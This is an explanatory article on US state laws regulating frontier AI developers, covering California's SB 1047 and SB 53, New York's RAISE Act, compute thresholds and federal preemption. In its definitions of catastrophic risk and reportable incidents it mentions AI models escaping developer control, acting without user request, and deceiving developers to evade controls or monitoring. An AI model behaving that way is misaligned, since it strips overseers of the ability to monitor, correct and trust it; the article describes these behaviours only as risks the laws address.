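# State AI safety laws in the United States and the legislators who wrote them

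## What state AI safety laws regulate and how they are made

State AI safety laws in the United States regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They address catastrophes in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a large cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report.

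The three laws share a set of core requirements, which the accounting firm KPMG compares in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document stating how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and must tell the state about any critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

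### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

Legislators who want to cover only the most powerful models need a test that a company can apply before it knows what its model can do. The three states use the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. To train a model, a developer runs it over a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the numerical values (the weights) that determine its output. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one operation. All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, was designed for general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, so a chess program would not qualify at any size.

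The threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run. Some accounts mistakenly give the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, including *Toward a Federal Framework*, a useful comparison of frontier bills from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 25,000 such chips would take about five months to perform 10^26 operations, and real training runs fall well short of the rated speed.

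Reaching the threshold would have cost roughly $100 million at early 2024 prices. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated this for the newer H100 chip in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed 40 percent efficiency and a price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives 34.7 million chip-hours and about $69 million. He then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which brought it to $104 million. He thought very few companies had spent that much on one run.

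The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers above it to notify the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump has since revoked the order, but state drafters kept the threshold. Heim and Koessler give several reasons for regulating by training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and greater capability brings greater potential for harm. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and the company that supplies the computers can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so the threshold automatically excludes small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that the burden is limited because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs,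 and only once or twice a year.

Compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and recommend using the threshold only as an initial filter, with tests of the model determining what precautions it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, reached much the same conclusion. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and a count of training operations misses the compute that developers now also use when the model answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers.

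Measuring a model's training compute also requires deciding which operations to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main training run, because later refinement usually added about 1 percent. Developers have since begun putting far more compute into the later stages. New York's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both adjust a model after the main run, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. With either method, regulators mostly have to rely on the company's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on reported compute in any of the jurisdictions it compared, including the EU and the United States.

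The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from public information. By its estimates, GPT-4, from 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold amount, and xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model to exceed the threshold. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Estimates for individual models can also be unreliable. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, which would put that model just over the threshold, "speculative". If training runs keep growing, the threshold will soon cover more than the one company it covered in early 2025. KPMG notes that the states will review their definitions every year.

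A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year. A start-up with less revenue that trained a frontier model would face only the lighter duties.

### Laws on building models and laws on using them

Most state AI laws concern subjects other than frontier-model safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 that became law. Governors signed two frontier-model laws that year, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

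Most state activity concerns how AI is used. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* gives examples from the first half of 2026. Six states, both Republican-led and Democratic-led, restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. Connecticut required employers to tell job applicants when they are dealing with an AI system. Connecticut, Washington and Utah required developers to embed data in images and video so that viewers can find out whether AI made or altered them, which is one response to deepfakes (realistic fabrications of real people). California added more laws in September, including the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists that law among 13 AI bills that Newsom signed on a single day.

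A law on hiring software binds the employer who uses it, starting when an applicant is affected, while a frontier law binds the company that trained the model, and some of its duties apply before any customer has used the model. New York, for example, will require developers to regularly summarize the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. A business does not become a developer under the RAISE Act just by buying an ordinary AI application.

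The distinction is not perfectly clear. Rules on labeling AI images apply to developers even though they address a use of AI. HB 286, a 2026 Utah bill, combined a catastrophe plan with a child-protection plan for chatbots.

### How a bill becomes law

Every bill has a legislator who introduces it and guides it through the legislature. Californians call that legislator the author, and use "sponsor" for an outside organization that proposes the bill, often supplies draft language and gathers support. In New York, Illinois and most other states, the sponsor is the legislator. For example, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, was the author of SB 53, and Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, was the sponsor of SB 315. Bills labeled SB began in a state senate, and those labeled AB or HB began in a lower house.

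The bill then goes to committees in each chamber, which hold hearings and can amend the bill or let it die. Much of the bargaining with companies and advocacy groups happens at this stage, and a provision may be added and removed within weeks. According to CSIS, a July 2025 amendment to SB 53 added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but the duty was gone from the enrolled text, the version that the legislature sends to the governor. Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

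A governor can sign or veto a bill. Legislatures can override a veto, but only with a supermajority (two thirds in California and New York, three fifths in Illinois), and they seldom do, so legislators who write bills have good reason to find out what the governor will accept. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and Wiener introduced a less strict one the next year.

In New York, much of that bargaining takes place after the legislature has voted. The governor may agree on changes with legislative leaders, sign the original bill, and leave the legislature to pass the changes as a separate bill. New Yorkers call these changes chapter amendments, because each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. Until the second bill passes, the original text is the law, and the deal depends on the leaders keeping their word. The legislature passed the RAISE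 Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and legislators introduced the agreed changes on January 6, 2026. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, according to a law firm's summary cited in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). KPMG describes the result as substantially different from what the legislature first passed, so descriptions of the act from 2025 may be out of date.

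### Preemption

Congress can override a state law because, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. This is called preemption.

Preemption is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it overrides. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would expressly bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Its savings clauses preserve other kinds of state law, such as rules for companies that deploy AI and protections for minors. A moratorium is blunter because it forbids states to make or enforce AI laws for a fixed number of years. The Senate removed a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025. Roll Call's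 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later, shorter proposal from Obernolte and Trahan.

Preemption is implied when the statute has no such clause but a court infers that it displaces state law. The court may find that federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states (field preemption). Or it may find that a company cannot obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do (conflict preemption). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a theory of implied preemption aimed at laws like Colorado's on AI discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, answered that the agency has no power to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group's director, Alan Butler, said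 at a panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave any direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

An express preemption clause can set a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within seven days. California now allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. A ceiling would bar states from requiring more than the federal rule, so it would override New York's deadline. A floor would let states require more, so New York's deadline would stand and only California's weaker one would be overridden. Trahan wants to turn the FRONTIER Act's clause into a floor, but Obernolte has not signed on, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

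As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. Proposals keep arriving, some from industry. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic circulated among congressional offices and that would preempt SB 53.

### Timeline, February 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California | California bill record |
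| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | CSIS |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | CSIS |
| July 1, 2025 | US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Lau and colleagues |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
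| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | CSIS |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | The Paypers |
| January 6, 2026 | New York legislators introduce the RAISE Act's chapter amendments | KPMG |
| February 12, 2026 | White House writes to Utah's Senate majority leader against HB 286 | Broadband Breakfast |
| March 20, 2026 | White House publishes a legislative framework seeking a national standard | Broadband Breakfast |
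| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act | Infobae |
| June 4, 2026 | Roll Call reports the Obernolte-Trahan draft with three-year preemption | Roll Call |
| June 16, 2026 | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states write against the three-year freeze | Broadband Breakfast |
| Mid-2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | KPMG |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comment on its preemption theory | Broadband Breakfast |
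| July 23, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 9, 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent AI evaluators and auditors | Lau and colleagues |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord | Lau and colleagues |
| October 4, 2026 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | Lau and colleagues |
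| October 16, 2026 | Politico reports Anthropic's draft federal bill | Lau and colleagues |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| November 10, 2026 | New York opens its registration portal for large frontier developers | Infobae |
| November 17, 2026 | New York's attorney general announces an AI enforcement unit | National Law Review |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan releases an outline that converts the FRONTIER Act's clause to a floor | Broadband Breakfast |
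| December 1, 2026 | Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, takes part in a Washington panel on preemption; he plans to reintroduce the bill | Keith |

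## The case for a duty of care: California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, is the strictest frontier-model bill that an American legislature has passed. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and the state attorney general could have sued developers that fell short. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The state laws enacted since then mostly require developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk rather than meet a standard of care.

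### Wiener and the bill's sponsors

Scott Wiener, a lawyer and former member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had represented the city in the state Senate since 2016. He was best known for bills that make cities allow more housing. He usually opened with an ambitious proposal, amended it as opponents raised objections, and returned with another version if it lost. His 2018 bill to permit apartment buildings near transit stops failed in its first committee, and a successor failed on the Senate floor in 2020, but Newsom signed a third version in 2025. Wiener had also legislated before where the federal government had stopped regulating. In 2018, after the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others, he wrote a California law to replace them.

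Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 to invite comment, and introduced SB 1047 the following February. Three advocacy groups sponsored it. One of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, helped write the text. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth organization, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on inequality and corporate power.

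Wiener's main argument was that AI companies had already conceded the need for precautions. In a statement from Senator Wiener's office (2024), he noted that they acknowledged the risks were real and growing, but objected that their voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." According to a summary of *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he presented the bill as a way to formalize safety tests that the companies had publicly promised to perform. On this view, the bill required little more than a careful company was already doing, but made it illegal for a company to drop its promises under competitive pressure. Some people in the industry shared his concern. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis that legislators received in June, opens with a letter from current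 and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of dangers as severe as human extinction.

### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to "covered models," defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

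In 2024 the two conditions for a new model were close to equivalent, by Jack Clark's estimate of training costs. Because computing gets cheaper, within a few years a developer could have trained a model well above 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it. But the bill had no revenue test, so a start-up with no sales that spent $100 million on a training run would have had the same duties as Google.

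The harms in question were "critical harms," the bill's counterpart to what later laws call catastrophic risk. The text lists four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carries it out or gives precise instructions for it
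- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties," whereas the later laws set numbers of deaths and injuries. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own acts had not caused or "materially enabled."

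### Reasonable care

Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. There is no fixed checklist, so a court decides after the fact whether the defendant did enough, often by looking at what others in the same business do. SB 1047 listed four considerations for the court, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

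A company could therefore have fully followed its own rules and still broken the law if those rules were too weak. The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it internally for most purposes, while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Opponents saw the bill's duty of care as open-ended liability for harms nobody had yet seen, with no agreed standard for precautions. Supporters answered that California companies already owe a duty of care under ordinary tort law, and that people injured by an AI model could sue whether or not the bill passed. They were right about lawsuits after an injury, but SB 1047 would also have let the state act before one. It would have established that developers owed a duty to prevent critical harms, which they could otherwise dispute in court, especially if a criminal had misused their model.

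### What developers would have had to do

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the equivalent of a frontier AI framework in later laws. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut a model down, specifically enough that an outsider could check whether the developer had complied. The developer would publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full version on request.

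The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which critics called a kill switch. This meant stopping a covered model's training and shutting down every copy under the developer's control. Before doing so, the developer had to consider whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. Developers would then have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Each year, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance that estimated the remaining risk.

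From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance with all of the bill's safety duties every year. Those duties included reasonable care, so the audit would have gone further than a third-party audit of whether a company follows its own framework. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Reportable incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

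Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and the developer could not stop them or retaliate. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It applied even if the company had broken no law or the dangerous model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported a problem.

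The bill also placed duties on cloud companies. The operator of a large computing cluster had to identify any customer using enough capacity to train a covered model and assess whether the customer meant to do so. The definition included only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations would take just under 12 days.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for violating its safety duties. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court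 order to stop the violation.

### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener amended the bill ten times. The amendments that the Assembly's appropriations committee approved on August 15 changed it most. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for a sponsor of the bill and calls it "light-touch," but his account of the main changes matches the final text.

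| Subject | Before August 15 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Penalties for safety violations | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Compliance filings | Certified under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, under existing law on false filings |
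| Fine-tuning | No permanent minimum | No duties below $10 million |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent in full to the new division | Published with redactions |
| Testing details | Specific tests set out before training | Specific tests recorded before release |
| Prices | Uniform price schedules for developers and cloud companies | No rule |

The change to penalties weakened the bill most. Under the final text, a developer that never hired an auditor or published a protocol would have owed no civil penalty unless harm or an imminent threat followed. Without either, the attorney general could only have asked a court to order compliance. Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" also helped developers, because a company that behaved sensibly would not have been at fault for harm it could not have foreseen. One change instead strengthened the bill by letting the public read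 the protocols and audit reports, which the earlier version had sent only to the state.

Calvin attributes the amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. He says the pricing rule was removed because of start-ups and larger companies, and the new division because of people worried about bureaucracy. Anthropic was the most influential single company. In July it had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and had asked him to drop the new division and any penalties that applied before harm occurred. Wiener said the August version addressed the company's core concerns.

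Anthropic still did not fully endorse the bill. In a letter covered by The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. Other opponents did not change their position. A week after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent legislators a *Floor Alert* (2024) declaring that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

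### The votes

The bill met almost no resistance in the spring. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, three Senate committees approved it without a dissenting vote, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21. Opposition grew over the summer as the industry campaigned against the bill. The Assembly's appropriations committee approved it 11 to 3, and the full Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9.

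Some press reports give a different Assembly count. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 for Bloomberg on the day of the vote, probably because members can add their votes after the first tally. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) has the official roll call, which lists all 48 supporters and 16 opponents. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill. Seven Democrats voted against it, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley.

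### Objections from developers, investors and Congress

Much of the opposition concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and modify them. Meta, then the leading American developer of such models, opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who argued in *Fortune* that it would damage open-source work and university research. A developer that has published its weights cannot switch off other people's copies or stop people from removing safeguards, so if it is liable for what others do with the model, its safest course is not to publish the weights.

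Supporters pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The August amendments also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and clarified that the original developer was responsible only for harm that its model had materially enabled. These changes protected researchers and hobbyists who adapt open models. They did less for Meta, which would still have had to explain in its protocol how it tested for risks from later modifications, and the bill expressly counted removing safeguards as a modification. If tests showed that a copy without safeguards could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer might have been unable to publish the weights lawfully. Wiener's supporters thought this was the right result, so the two sides disagreed on this point about policy rather than about what the text meant.

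The start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that vague liability would frighten young companies and their investors. Wiener's answer was the $100 million threshold. A company that built a product on another developer's model, or fine-tuned one cheaply, had no duties under the bill. This addresses most of the objection, but a few heavily funded start-ups do train models at that cost, and the bill made no allowance for their lack of revenue. Many other start-ups depend on free open models and would have suffered if large developers had stopped publishing them.

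OpenAI argued in an August letter that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. The Chamber of Commerce also called for a national approach, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, opposed the bill. Wiener replied that he too would prefer a federal law but that Congress showed no sign of passing one. He added that OpenAI had not criticized any of the bill's provisions in its letter. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it exempted work for the federal government where its requirements conflicted with federal ones.

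Opponents also predicted that AI companies would leave the state. CalChamber (2024) claimed after the veto that the bill would have put California's position as the global center of AI "at tremendous risk." But the bill defined a developer by what it trained, regardless of where it was headquartered. A company that moved to Texas and kept selling its model to Californians would have gained little.

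The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply. Supporters and opponents both relied on forecasts, because Epoch AI's estimates indicate that no model had yet crossed the bill's computing threshold when the legislature voted.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom accepted only part of the industry's case. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. He also rejected the argument that regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

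Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He argued that it might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to even "the most basic functions" of a large model whether or not it operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

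The point about small models is sound, because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. The agency that would have reset the threshold each year could not have kept up, because the bill fixed the $100 million minimum. The bill also made no provision for specialized models, whereas President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

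But this is a reason to cover more models, and Newsom's veto left California with no safety duties for models of any size. Covering cheaper models would also have burdened start-ups, which was what worried the bill's other critics. Senator Wiener's office objected that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

The complaint about use is weaker, partly because it misdescribes the bill. The bill covered models based on their size, but its central duty depended on how dangerous a model was. It required developers to test whether a model could cause a critical harm, and reasonable care demands less where the risk is low. Newsom was right that some costs fell on safe models, since a large model that proved harmless would still have needed a protocol, an annual audit and a shutdown capability. But the bill did not set standards for each function a model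 performed.

A law based on use would also have missed most of the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor who opposed the bill, compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that governments should regulate the application. That approach works for hospitals and banks, which will obey rules about how they use AI. Someone making a biological weapon is already committing a serious crime and will ignore such rules. The developer may be the only law-abiding party who could prevent the harm. A thief can also steal a model's weights, or a model can escape its developer's control, before anyone has used it in a way that a state could classify as high-risk.

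Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and cited the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. The bill already required developers to consider that institute's guidance and to keep records of their tests, which would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

Reactions to the veto split along the same lines as the earlier debate. The Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor, while Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies," according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

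A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's next bill, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he had evidently not considered regulation by size unacceptable in itself. A crude threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light, and SB 53 imposes no duty of reasonable care and does not require a shutdown capability or an audit.

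## The case for disclosure: California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the state. It also requires the largest developers to publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risk. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be and gives no official the power to block a release. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

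The veto explains the change of approach. Newsom had said that regulation needed better evidence about what AI systems can do, and had asked a group of academics to advise him. Wiener's first version of SB 53, in early 2025, mostly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. That version disappointed some advocates who wanted the earlier bill's reporting and auditing duties back, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On July 9, about three weeks after the academics published their final report, Wiener announced amendments that added disclosure duties based on it. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed advice he had asked for.

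### The working group and "trust but verify"

Three scholars led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the draft's reviewers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published on June 17, 2025, took no position on any particular bill.

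The California Report on Frontier AI Policy started from an "evidence dilemma" described by an international panel of experts. Legislators who act on thin evidence may write useless rules, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The evidence was already clear for some harms, such as scams and fake intimate images, and incomplete but growing for AI-assisted biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. The report cited OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

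The group proposed making developers produce more of the evidence, because developers know the most about their models and were disclosing little. In Stanford's 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent about what they did to reduce those risks.

The group based its case for checking companies' disclosures on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful, while their own research confirmed that it was. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with considerable accuracy while the company called such forecasts speculative. The group therefore proposed a "trust but verify" approach, which would rely on developers' expertise but let outsiders test their claims through independent evaluation, whistleblower protections,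 and reports of incidents after release. It also proposed a legal safe harbor for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid the testing that would expose a model's flaws.

The group stated that "transparency alone is insufficient." Independent studies linking smoking to cancer were public by the 1950s, yet tobacco companies still confused people about them. The tobacco case is also relevant to preemption, because weaker federal regulation overrode states' attempts to respond more forcefully.

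SB 53 adopts only part of this program. It requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator, and it gives researchers no safe harbor.

### Who is covered

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer," meaning a person or company that has trained or begun training a frontier model. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations, including those for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The law therefore does not cover a firm that adapts someone else's frontier model with little computing of its own.

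The law places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. Unlike SB 1047, it has no test based on training cost. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

The law addresses three ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe:

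- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Risks from information already available in similar form elsewhere do not count, and neither do risks from lawful federal activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

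### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. It must describe its approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those tests
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
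- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

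Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report.

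Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Some risks arise before release, when a company's own staff use a model. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

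All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
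- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The first definition is surprisingly narrow. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of its model's weights if nobody was hurt. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if no one has been harmed.

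Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but starting in 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymized summary each year. The office may also let developers satisfy the reporting rules by following a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Whistleblowers, false statements and penalties

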